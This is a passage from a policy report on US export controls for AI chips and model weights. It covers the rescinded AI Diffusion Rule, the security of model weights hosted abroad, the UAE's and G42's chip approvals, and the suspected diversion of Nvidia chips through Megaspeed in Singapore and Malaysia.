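The control exempted weights that a developer had published for anyone to download, and developers remained free to publish more. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, even if they had passed $10^{26}$ operations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains. BIS would find the best published model by averaging results on widely used benchmarks, then estimate how many operations it would take to train a closed model that performed as well. Closed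 models trained with fewer operations than that were exempt.

The second exemption is sensible because restricting a model is pointless when a better one is freely available. But it also meant that a Chinese company could loosen the American control by publishing a strong enough model. The number of operations "needed" also depends on whose training methods one assumes, and developers do not usually disclose theirs.

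Exporting controlled weights to any destination required a license. BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial if the recipient was headquartered outside Tier 1. Companies headquartered in Tier 1 could use a license exception, which let an American developer keep its weights in Tier 2 if the facility met the rule's requirements for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. Those requirements were due to apply from January 15, 2026, eight months after the rest of the rule.

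The control also applied to foreign developers. If a company in Paris trained a model past the threshold on H100s, US law covered the weights because those chips had produced them. US law still covered the weights after someone fine-tuned or compressed the model.

The rule used the same classification number to restrict rentals of computing power. Tier 1 chip buyers had to promise not to rent their chips to any company from outside Tier 1 for training a model covered by ECCN 4E091, and validated operators had a similar condition. Cloud providers inside the United States were warned that they might be assisting an unlicensed export of the weights if they helped such a company train a covered model. A National Law Review article describes this as an attempt to close the loophole that let Chinese developers rent chips they could not buy. The rule still allowed renting computing power to run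 a finished model.

### Why a model hosted abroad is easier to steal

Developers can serve foreign customers without sending the model weights abroad. When a user in Abu Dhabi queries a model in a Virginia data center, only the question and the answer cross the border. BIS placed no new restrictions on this kind of access. The distance is about 11,000 kilometers each way, so the round trip through optical fiber takes a little over a tenth of a second. That delay hardly matters for a written answer that takes ten seconds to appear, but it can matter for spoken conversation. Cheap electricity and local laws on where data must stay are often better reasons than delay to host a model abroad.

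Once a developer does host it there, the chips in that country need the complete weights in their memory. Each additional site has its own technicians, administrators and suppliers, and sits under a government that may be able to order a search. If each site has an independent chance $p$ of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of $n$ sites does so is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

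If $p$ were 1 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the risk would be 1 percent with one site and 18 percent with twenty. Real sites are not independent, because an attacker who finds a flaw in one company's software can use it at every site that runs it. Sites also differ in security, and a thief can choose the least secure. BIS noted that stolen weights can be copied and sent anywhere instantly, so a theft from a small data center harms the developer as much as one from headquarters.

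The rule required operators to monitor and limit the flow of data through every connection from which someone could reach the weights. If the limit still allowed the weights to be extracted within six months, the connection could offer only a narrow, reviewed interface, such as one that accepts questions and returns answers. Extracting a one-terabyte model in six months takes about 63 kilobytes per second. Perhaps 160 people reading answers at the same time would use that much, so any popular service would exceed it. In practice, the reviewed interface would have provided most of the protection, and the speed limit would have covered maintenance connections that don't need to carry much data.

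The best-known scale for judging such protections comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues proposed five security levels, defined by the attacker that a developer could probably stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable state services
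5. the top-priority operations of those services

RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" judged that companies would need government help to reach security level 5. One of its main recommendations was to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely watched systems, which is hard to do when a model is hosted in many countries.

Leading developers have adopted parts of this scheme. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard alongside its Claude Opus 4 model. The standard requires a second person to approve access to the weights and limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic still used it for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework recommended RAND's level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams, and lower levels for less dangerous abilities. The Financial Times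 reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had isolated sensitive technology on offline computers, added fingerprint checks and blocked outgoing internet connections by default.

These security standards do not guarantee protection against the Chinese state. Anthropic's standard explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers from the threats it covers. FedRAMP High, the main security condition in the Diffusion Rule, is demanding by commercial standards, but the US government does not accept it for classified information.

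Another problem is that a host country's technicians have physical access to the processors every day. Some processors can keep data encrypted in memory so that even the data center's owner can't read it, which in principle would let a developer use a data center it didn't trust. But *TEE.fail*, an October 2025 paper from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company, showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from such processors.

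### The threshold and the models of 2026

A fixed number of training operations is a poor guide to what a model can do if developers learn to train strong models with fewer operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than $10^{26}$ training operations.

By that account, ECCN 4E091 would not have applied to most of them, and neither would its conditions for storing weights abroad.

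The rental restrictions had the same weakness, possibly with worse consequences. They applied only to training runs that would produce a model covered by ECCN 4E091. If a Chinese developer could train a strong model with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, these restrictions would not have stopped it from renting the chips in a Tier 1 country.

BIS would also have depended largely on each developer to report its own total, and developers have some reason to prefer a low one.

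BIS might have lowered this threshold as training became more efficient, since it had revised its chip controls in 2023 and twice in 2024. But a lower threshold could also have caught weaker models trained less efficiently. BIS already intended to use benchmarks to decide which closed models were exempt, and it would have done better to use them to decide which models to control.

### Objections from allies and chipmakers

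The European Commission objected that the rule divided the European Union. Ten of its 27 members were in Tier 1 and the other 17, including Poland, Greece and Portugal, were in Tier 2. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said EU countries were an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

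BIS could reasonably reply that chips could have leaked out of the EU through whichever member enforced the rules least, and that Tier 2 buyers still had the small-order exception and the validated routes. But it published only its two general criteria and did not explain why Spain met them and Portugal did not. Most of the affected governments could see only that Washington had stopped trusting them with H100s between December and January.

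Companies complained about the paperwork, and the Commerce Department agreed with them when it abandoned the rule. It said the requirements would have burdened businesses and "stifled American innovation", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The complaint had some basis. The rule required a universal operator to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a data center in a new location and 60 days before moving chips between countries. A buyer outside Tier 1 that needed more than 1,700 H100s a year, and was not a validated operator, needed a license that would generally last one year instead of the usual four.

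In other ways the rule reduced delays. BIS promised to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days. An operator with that status no longer needed a license for each shipment, even to countries such as the UAE, where every H100 had required one. The burden fell mainly on sales that had previously needed no license, which were the sales BIS knew least about.

Nvidia and its American competitor AMD argued mainly that buyers who could not get enough American chips would turn to Chinese ones. Smith told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for the AI they wanted. The chipmakers had a commercial interest in their argument, but it could still be correct.

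The argument was weak in the short term, because China had few advanced chips to sell. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who ran BIS and had just abandoned the rule, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China. That is about as many chips as the rule allocated to four Tier 2 countries, but with less total computing power. The argument was stronger in the longer term. A government planning a data center for 2030 would want to know how many chips it could buy then, and BIS had set no allocations beyond 2027. Even a country that never reached its limit might have bought some Chinese equipment as insurance.

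### Withdrawal, and what protects weights now

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, and Kessler told enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. The older controls on China, most of the Middle East and subsidiaries of Chinese companies remained in force, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes.

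The announcement did not formally repeal the rule. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that BIS had not specifically addressed the control on model weights, so a cautious developer could not be sure of its own legal position. In November 2025, according to Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to decide whether the press release was itself a rule. If it was, the department would have had to submit it to Congress. The administration sent a draft replacement for review in late February 2026 and later withdrew it without explanation. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* says the draft would have required investment from foreign companies.

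On November 19, 2026, a new rule on renting out advanced chips took effect and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. It deleted the control on model weights (ECCN 4E091), the provision that extended US law to weights trained abroad, and the exceptions for Tier 1 and small orders, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It also removed the program for validated data-center operators, whose first version BIS had created in October 2024, before the Diffusion Rule.

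No US export rule now deals specifically with model weights. An American developer can copy its best model to a data center in India or the UAE without getting a license for the weights or meeting any federal security standard. If someone then steals the weights and sends them to China, prosecuting the thief would do little good.

Laws on AI developers provide some protection. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models on the European market and for the physical infrastructure they run on. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the threshold in ECCN 4E091, so it probably covers some models that the American control would have missed. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but its threshold for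 a frontier model is $10^{26}$ operations, the same as in ECCN 4E091.

BIS can also protect weights indirectly by attaching security conditions to a chip license, as it has for the Emirati company G42. This works only when the chips need a license. A developer that rents H100s already running in Canada needs no permission from BIS, so the security of its weights depends on its own precautions and its contract with the data center.

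## The United Arab Emirates and G42: capital and energy in exchange for chips

In July 2026 BIS stopped requiring a license for advanced chips sent to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that American officials had long suspected of passing technology to China. BIS attaches its security conditions to licenses, so it gave up its usual way to set terms for G42's chips. In the previous 16 months the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, signed the Pax Silica Declaration and fought alongside American forces against Iran.

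G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. When BIS asks the Emirati government for help checking on G42, the officials it asks may answer to him.

### Huawei equipment and the break with China

G42 worked with Chinese technology companies from its early years. Huawei, the telecommunications firm that the United States has restricted since 2019, supplied some of G42's equipment, and G42 held shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee says that Sheikh Tahnoon built close business relationships with Huawei and the genetics company BGI. The report links both companies to the Chinese military.

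The equipment itself was a worry because a company that supplies a data center's servers or network switches usually also supplies their software updates, and sometimes the repair staff. The company could use either to copy the data customers store there.

In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. A month later, Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting G42. The company denied any connection to the Chinese government or its military industry, and in February 2024 it said it had sold its Chinese investments.

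Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed a security agreement worked out with the American and Emirati governments. G42 agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud, and the New York Times reported that it also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations.

It is much harder to verify that G42's owners have given up their Chinese investments than to check whether a data center still contains Huawei equipment. The Senate staff report cites press accounts suggesting that G42 moved the investments to a new investment firm to obscure its links with Beijing. If so, the sale may have changed little beyond the name of the owner.

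The most serious allegation is that G42 gave Huawei technology that China used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that US intelligence agencies had learned of this in 2022. According to Middle East Eye, the newspaper's anonymous sources said the technology included software to optimize the missiles' flight. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, wrote in its summary of the report that Huawei had passed the technology to the Chinese military.

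Middle East Eye calls the software G42 technology, while the Senate staff report calls it American. The difference matters legally because, if G42 developed the software itself and used nothing American, US export law probably did not cover the transfer.

The missile report's sources are anonymous. G42 denied military ties before the report came out, so its denial does not address the details. The alleged transfer also took place before G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers. But if the report is right, software and know-how leaked, and a chip inventory would not have revealed the leak.

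### Electricity, investment and the first chip approvals

The UAE had electricity and capital to offer, and American AI companies needed both. When President Trump visited in May 2025, the two governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Each of Nvidia's GB300 processors, the company's best in late 2025, needs roughly 2.5 kilowatts, counting its share of cooling and networking, so the full campus could power about two million. G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

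In return, the UAE promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. It had already pledged in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, about two and a half times the UAE's annual output.

That spring a Lawfare article pointed out that the UAE could use the pledge as leverage to get the AI Diffusion Rule rescinded or to improve its position under it. The Commerce Department announced the rescission on May 13, two days before Trump reached Abu Dhabi. The pledge may have helped, but chipmakers and European governments had also been asking for the rule to be rescinded.

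The chips took much longer. The Cipher Brief quoted John Moolenaar, the Republican who succeeded Gallagher, as saying such deals needed "verifiable guardrails". Later in 2025, Middle East Eye reported that officials were holding up the sales because they were worried about China, and were still debating whether to sell directly to a company owned by Sheikh Tahnoon.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 GB300s, or their equivalent, to G42. A GB300 performs roughly two and a half times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the approved maximum was equivalent to nearly 90,000 H100s. The Diffusion Rule's default allocation for the entire UAE had been the equivalent of 50,000 H100s over three years.

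Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* notes that this was still far below the 100,000 chips a year that G42 had sought. The department reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges, and it also imposed "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Because the department used the same approval to get both money and security, outsiders cannot easily tell how much of one it accepted in place of the other.

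The UAE signed the Pax Silica Declaration on January 14, 2026, but signing did not change the license requirements it faced. In February, G42 announced a voluntary system for tracking its chips cryptographically and verifying who uses them. Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, quotes Jacob Helberg, the coalition's architect, telling a House committee that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was using G42's clusters improperly. Helberg had just brought the UAE into Pax Silica, so he was not a neutral judge. According to Just Security, G42 had received only a "first batch" of chips, of undisclosed size, as of July.

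### What the July 2026 rule changed

The BIS rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, took effect on July 10. It removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover chemical and biological weapons and missile technology, and added it to A:5, the group of close partners. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the change to the UAE's defense partnership with the United States, its support in the war against Iran and its commitment to preventing diversion.

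The UAE's exit from the D groups affects many goods besides chips. For instance, an American company can now send a drone to an Emirati trade show without a license, and American engineers face fewer restrictions on helping with Emirati drones and rockets.

Joining A:5 would normally have removed the license requirement for chips, but BIS kept one specifically for the UAE. Without it, a trading company in Dubai could have bought H100s as freely as one in Japan.

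According to the law firm Covington, BIS did so by relying on the worldwide license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had declined to enforce for 14 months but had never formally repealed.

BIS then added a list of approved entities to the EAR as Supplement No. 8 to part 740. Only these organizations can receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license. The list also determines who can use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a license exception for other sensitive goods, including some military items.

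| Approved entity | Advanced chips | Other goods under STA | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | No date set |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No date set |

The approval for government agencies does not extend to state-owned corporations or contractors, so the Ministry of Defense can receive H100s without a license but the national oil company can't. American companies also have to be on the list, and Anthropic, for one, is not. The rule covers all subsidiaries of the eight American companies but names only one subsidiary of G42 besides Core42, so G42's other subsidiaries probably need their own approvals.

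Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) calls this an entity-specific framework. Any company in the UAE can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives no role to the Defense and Energy departments, which normally help review export licenses.

Approved entities can receive any number of chips. The rule does not repeat the security and reporting requirements from November 2025 or require G42 to keep its voluntary tracking system. G42 may have accepted such terms in an agreement that neither government has published. The Diffusion Rule would have limited an approved Emirati operator to the equivalent of about 270,000 H100s at the end of 2026 and required yearly security assessments and an inventory every six months.

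### One shipment through the test

A shipment of advanced chips to the UAE is exempt from the license requirement only if the ultimate consignee and all end users are on the list. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that finally takes delivery. It is often also the end user, but a company can take delivery on behalf of others.

Suppose a server maker in Texas gets an order for 1,000 servers, each with eight H100s, for a data center in Abu Dhabi. A leasing company in Dubai pays for them, a freight company carries them from the airport, and Core42 takes delivery and runs them all. Core42 is both the ultimate consignee and the only end user, so the maker can ship without a license. The leasing and freight companies do not need to be on the list because neither keeps or uses the servers.

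Now suppose Core42 plans to hand 100 of the servers to a state-owned oil company, which will run them in its own building. The oil company is an end user and is not on the list, so the whole order needs a license. The maker could split the order and send the other 900 servers without one.

If BIS looked only at the consignee, any company in the UAE could get chips by asking Core42 to order them. If it looked only at the end user, an unlisted warehouse could take delivery, claim that the chips were for Microsoft and send them elsewhere. Requiring the consignee and the end user to be on the list prevents both schemes in theory, but the exporter still depends on the buyer to name the end users truthfully.

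Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to keep screening buyers and end uses as they would for any other sale. Buyers on the list are still subject to the EAR's other controls on who uses a chip and for what. The server maker needs a license if it knows that Core42, though an approved entity, is buying for a company headquartered in China.

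The test applies again if the servers change hands within the UAE. Core42 would need a license to sell them to a private hospital in Dubai. It would also need one to send them to Kazakhstan, because the list covers only transactions to or within the UAE.

The test is harder to apply to customers who rent the servers over a network. Because BIS counts the operator as the end user, Core42 could rent out all 8,000 H100s to customers that are not on the list. But the November 2026 rule on rented chips generally requires a license for chips going to any data center that gives companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP of computing power in total, or about 760 H100s.

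The November rule also gave the license requirement for the UAE its own legal basis, in place of the Diffusion Rule. According to Holland & Knight, chips for the UAE still need a license unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities.

Oddly, the rules for American companies are looser in Malaysia than in the UAE, even though BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) names Malaysia as one of five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Any company headquartered in the United States can receive chips in Malaysia without a license if the exporter files reports, whereas in the UAE it must be on the list. Among local companies, G42 can get chips without a license, but its Malaysian counterparts cannot. BIS also warned that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, so the UAE could in principle lose its place in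 A:5.

### The April 2027 deadline

The approval of G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days, from July 10, 2026 to April 6, 2027. BIS explains in the preamble to the rule that if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must reapply to stay on the list.

BIS did not define "US company." EnterpriseAM, a business news service, asked whether G42 could qualify by incorporating in an American state or would have to sell a majority stake to American investors. The export-control experts it consulted had never encountered such a condition and did not know whether to take it seriously.

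The list is stricter than the preamble. Under a note to the list, the approval "shall automatically expire" on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, with no exception for becoming a US company. Even if G42 reincorporated in Delaware in March, it would be wise to get that notice before ordering more chips.

Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to go further than reincorporating and become a US company with mostly American owners, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal story syndicated in Hindustan Times. G42 told EnterpriseAM that it already had substantial ties to the United States and would comply with all applicable requirements, but it declined to discuss its corporate plans.

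Incorporation alone would have some legal effect, such as applying the EAR's limits on Americans who support advanced chip production in China to G42. But the same people could still run the same data centers. Majority American ownership would change more, although a minority shareholder who is also the UAE's national security adviser would keep a good deal of influence over the data centers in Abu Dhabi.

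G42 could also lose customers if it became an American company. It sells "sovereign AI", meaning computing power that governments can use while keeping legal and political control over their data. American investigators with a warrant can demand data from US companies wherever they store it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise the core pitch".

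The deadline gives Washington limited leverage. G42 has almost nine months to buy as many chips as suppliers will sell it, and the deadline gives it a reason to order early. Expiry would not bring back chips already in Abu Dhabi, and it could disrupt American companies' plans. If servers for OpenAI went to G42 as the ultimate consignee, they would need a license after April 6 even though OpenAI's own approval has no end date.

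### Warnings from Commerce Department staff

Some Commerce Department staff opposed the change. In July 2026 Ari Hawkins and Ben Johansen of POLITICO reported that staff had warned of major security risks and that the White House had gone ahead anyway. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited their article in an August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), writing that career staff had warned the technology could end up in China and that the administration had overruled their recommendations.

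Warren also objected that the UAE belongs to none of the four multilateral export control regimes, in which governments coordinate their controls on weapons and sensitive technology. Every other country in A:5 belongs to at least one. The table in the July rule supports her claim about the UAE, which it marks under A:5 but under none of the four regime columns.

BIS argued in the rule that the UAE has become a regional leader in controlling strategic goods, and noted that it stations an export control officer there who works with local authorities. Membership in a multilateral export-control regime would not have settled whether the UAE enforces its controls, since Japan and Norway were full members of CoCom when their companies equipped the Soviet navy's propeller plant. BIS gave no figures on inspections or prosecutions in the UAE, which would have been better evidence than a description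 of the country's laws. Warren called the UAE a leading hub for diverting controlled technology to the Middle East and China.

Warren overstated one point when she wrote that G42 had gained license-free access to advanced chips "and other sensitive U.S. technology". The list approves G42 only for advanced computing items.

Her letter also quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the United States had intercepted communications about G42. According to the report, China aimed to use its relationship with the company to steal American technology and AI algorithms. This is evidence of what China wanted, but G42 could have been either a willing partner or a target.

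Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE's help against Iran did not show that it could keep a data center secure. The war gave Washington good reason to trust the UAE's armed forces, but protecting a model's weights from a bribed technician takes different skills.

### How capital gives leverage over the gatekeeper

An export license is a safeguard only if the issuing agency can realistically refuse to grant it. The UAE had several ways to make refusal difficult.

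The UAE's government could link investment to chips. In the press release announcing the chip approvals, BIS also mentioned the UAE's promise of matching investment in American data centers, although the size of a buyer's investments has nothing to do with whether it will divert chips. The July rule also values Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. That figure probably includes shares and bonds, since official US statistics put direct investment from the UAE in the tens of billions.

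American companies also stood to lose if chip shipments stopped. EnterpriseAM reports that Emirati investors own shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, while Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake own shares in G42. Industry analysts cited by the Wall Street Journal said the wider access could be worth billions of dollars. Emirati officials seeking a license therefore have influential American companies on their side.

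The most controversial payment was for a stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business that Trump's family had recently started. Four days before Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of the company. Trump later reported $263 million in income from the sale, one of the largest items in his financial disclosure for 2025. BIS said in the July rule that it intended to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs.

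The White House has denied any conflict of interest. At a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, replied that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump's family or World Liberty executives, and called the July rule one of the administration's most significant achievements. In a follow-up letter, Kamlager-Dove's office noted that Kessler had not said whether Lutnick had held such conversations. Earlier in 2026, House Oversight Democrats had asked for an examination of who approved the UAE's chip licenses, including whether career staff or political appointees made the decisions.

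No public evidence shows that the World Liberty investment caused the July rule, and the war is a plausible explanation on its own. People familiar with the discussions told the Wall Street Journal that Emirati officials lobbied the White House directly after the fighting began. The officials argued that India had gained better trade status after becoming a Major Defense Partner in 2016, and they found the White House more receptive than before. The investment still does damage because outsiders cannot tell whether the administration overruled its export-control staff for security reasons.

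American leverage also worked, at least at first. G42 began replacing its Chinese equipment before it was assured of large chip deliveries, and it almost certainly did so mainly because it wanted American chips. But unlike the 1980s agreements with countries outside CoCom, the July 2026 rule also rewarded investment and military help, neither of which makes it harder to take chips or model weights out of Abu Dhabi.

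### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia has not signed the Pax Silica Declaration, but its state-owned AI company, Humain, received the same approval as G42 in November 2025, for up to 35,000 GB300s. That was about 6 percent of the 600,000 chips over three years that Humain had announced. Saudi Arabia remains in Country Group D:4, so Humain still needs licenses.

Qatar signed the declaration two days before the UAE did. It is also still in D:4, and BIS has not created a list of approved entities for it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the November rule kept the license requirement for D:4 countries.

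| Country | Signed Pax Silica | Country Group | Who can receive advanced chips without a license |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | January 14, 2026 | A:5, with an exception for chips | Government agencies, G42 and Core42 until April 2027, eight American companies |
| Qatar | January 12, 2026 | D:4 | Nobody |
| Saudi Arabia | No | D:4 | Nobody |

Investment pledges do not explain the difference well. Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion in May 2025 and raised this to almost $1 trillion in November, and the White House valued its agreements with Qatar at $1.2 trillion in trade and investment. These totals are hard to compare because they mix purchases with investments and cover different periods, but all three governments made very large offers. The UAE's part in the war more likely explains the timing of its promotion, and G42's break with Chinese suppliers had made it easier to defend.

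Warren asked Lutnick whether BIS planned to add to A:5 any more countries that belong to no multilateral regime. Saudi Arabia and Qatar belong to none, and both can now cite a precedent.

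## Megaspeed: chips bought through Singapore and installed in Malaysia and Indonesia

While G42 waited for its first American chips, Megaspeed International, a little-known company in Singapore, was buying them by the tens of thousands. It rents out computing power from data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. Sellers could send H100s to any of these three countries without a license. That did not change for Singapore and Malaysia until the November 2026 rule on rented chips. American officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips ended up in China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no government has announced charges against it. Inquiries continue in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia.

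Most of the known purchases came before Singapore helped found Pax Silica in December 2025, so the coalition did not open this route. But Singapore and the United States were both members throughout 2026, and Singapore still could not get the evidence it wanted from American authorities.

### From a game company's subsidiary to a major chip buyer

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026), the company took its current name in March 2023, when all its shares went to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who was Megaspeed's managing director for the next eight months. The United States had first restricted sales of advanced chips to China five months before the shares changed hands.

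In November 2023 the shares changed hands again, going to Swiftdata, a weeks-old Singapore company owned by the Singaporean businessman Tan Yong Pong, also known as James Tan. Four days later Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Partners get priority when they order the newest chips.

Company records therefore showed a Singaporean owner, but may not have shown who was in charge. Culper Research, an investment firm that had bet against Nvidia's stock, quoted a Megaspeed employee as saying that Huang was "actually still our boss". Singapore's home affairs ministry, which had no such financial interest, described Huang as Megaspeed's chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers in June 2025, 19 months after she had stopped being a registered director.

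Who ran Megaspeed, and from where, matters legally because the October 2023 rule also covered companies headquartered in China. Nvidia has said that Megaspeed is owned and operated entirely outside China and has no Chinese shareholders. A letter from Senator Cotton's office (2025), which relies on a New York Times report, says that most of Megaspeed's executives were based in China and that Tan lived in Shanghai. If the company's real headquarters was in China, its imports into Malaysia would have needed licenses even if the chips stayed where they were installed.

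Bloomberg estimated from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing about 136,000 chips, between 2023 and November 2025. More than half were Blackwells, such as the GB300, from the generation after the H100. If the rest were comparable to H100s, Megaspeed's purchases were equivalent to over 200,000 H100s, or four times the default three-year allocation Malaysia would have received under the AI Diffusion Rule.

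Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. During 2024, its assets grew from $33 million to about $3 billion and its revenue from zero to $294 million, according to filings summarized in HeadTopics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*. A bank or supplier would normally want to know where such a company was getting its money.

Large Nvidia sales to Singapore are not suspicious in themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that the revenue Nvidia recorded there grew from $2.3 billion to $23.7 billion in two years. But according to Nvidia's filings, many customers have their invoices sent to Singapore while the products are "almost always shipped elsewhere". The revenue figure is therefore weak evidence of where the chips are.

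### Renting to Alibaba was lawful, but shipping to Shanghai was not

Megaspeed is suspected of renting computing power to Chinese companies. Separately, it or people connected with it are suspected of sending the chips themselves to China.

Renting chips was generally lawful at the time, as long as they stayed outside China. Megaspeed's main known customer was the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Megaspeed had named Alibaba as an anchor customer when it applied to become an Nvidia partner, according to a Wall Street Journal story published in Hindustan Times as *The Alice Huang associate accused of funneling Nvidia chips to China*.

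Reuters later reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, covering $13.3 billion of business. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* reproduces the main figures. One entry is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, from an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore called Apex Enterprise Solutions. Another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both work out at about $3.45 million per system:

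$$\frac{2{,}120{,}000{,}000}{615} \approx \frac{1{,}520{,}000{,}000}{440} \approx 3{,}450{,}000$$

Apex therefore seems to have put down the full price of the hardware it planned to rent. This would explain how Megaspeed could buy so many chips with so little cash. It also makes the rental look much like a purchase in which the buyer leaves the goods in Malaysia. US rules nevertheless treated Megaspeed as the end user because it operated the hardware.

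The documents do not identify who finally used the computing power, and they do not show any hardware reaching China.

Shipping the chips to China without a license would have been illegal under US law. Anonymous sources familiar with the business told the Wall Street Journal that Megaspeed had sent some servers from Malaysia to Century Litong, a Shanghai technology company. Until 2024, one of Century Litong's main shareholders was a firm that Huang had set up with Kang Wei, whom the newspaper calls her husband. Neither Megaspeed nor Century Litong responded to the newspaper.

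The evidence is firmer that restricted chips reached a data center in Shanghai called the Yangtze River Delta Project. Companies there used their servers as collateral for loans, and the lenders' filings described the servers, sometimes with serial numbers. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, which carries Bloomberg's report, says one filing from November 2026 lists a GB300 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell chips. Bloomberg looked up the serial number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the rack, but Gigabyte would not name its customer.

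The site has connections to Megaspeed. Kang is its president, and the company that pledged the rack says it provides services to Megaspeed. In 2024, Megaspeed also showed investors an image of the site as its largest data center, without telling them which country it was in. But Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed itself had sent Nvidia hardware there.

One shipment record shows how such equipment could travel. In May 2025 another company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, received $11 million of goods by air from Malaysia. They were listed on the customs document as "storage chassis", the metal cases that hold disk drives, but under the product code for servers. Each cost $264,108, far too much for a case but about right for a server with eight H100-class chips. At that price the shipment contained about 42 servers, or perhaps 330 chips. Bloomberg did not identify the sender, so the record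 is evidence of a route from Malaysia to Shanghai but not of Megaspeed's involvement.

### Five attempts to check on the chips

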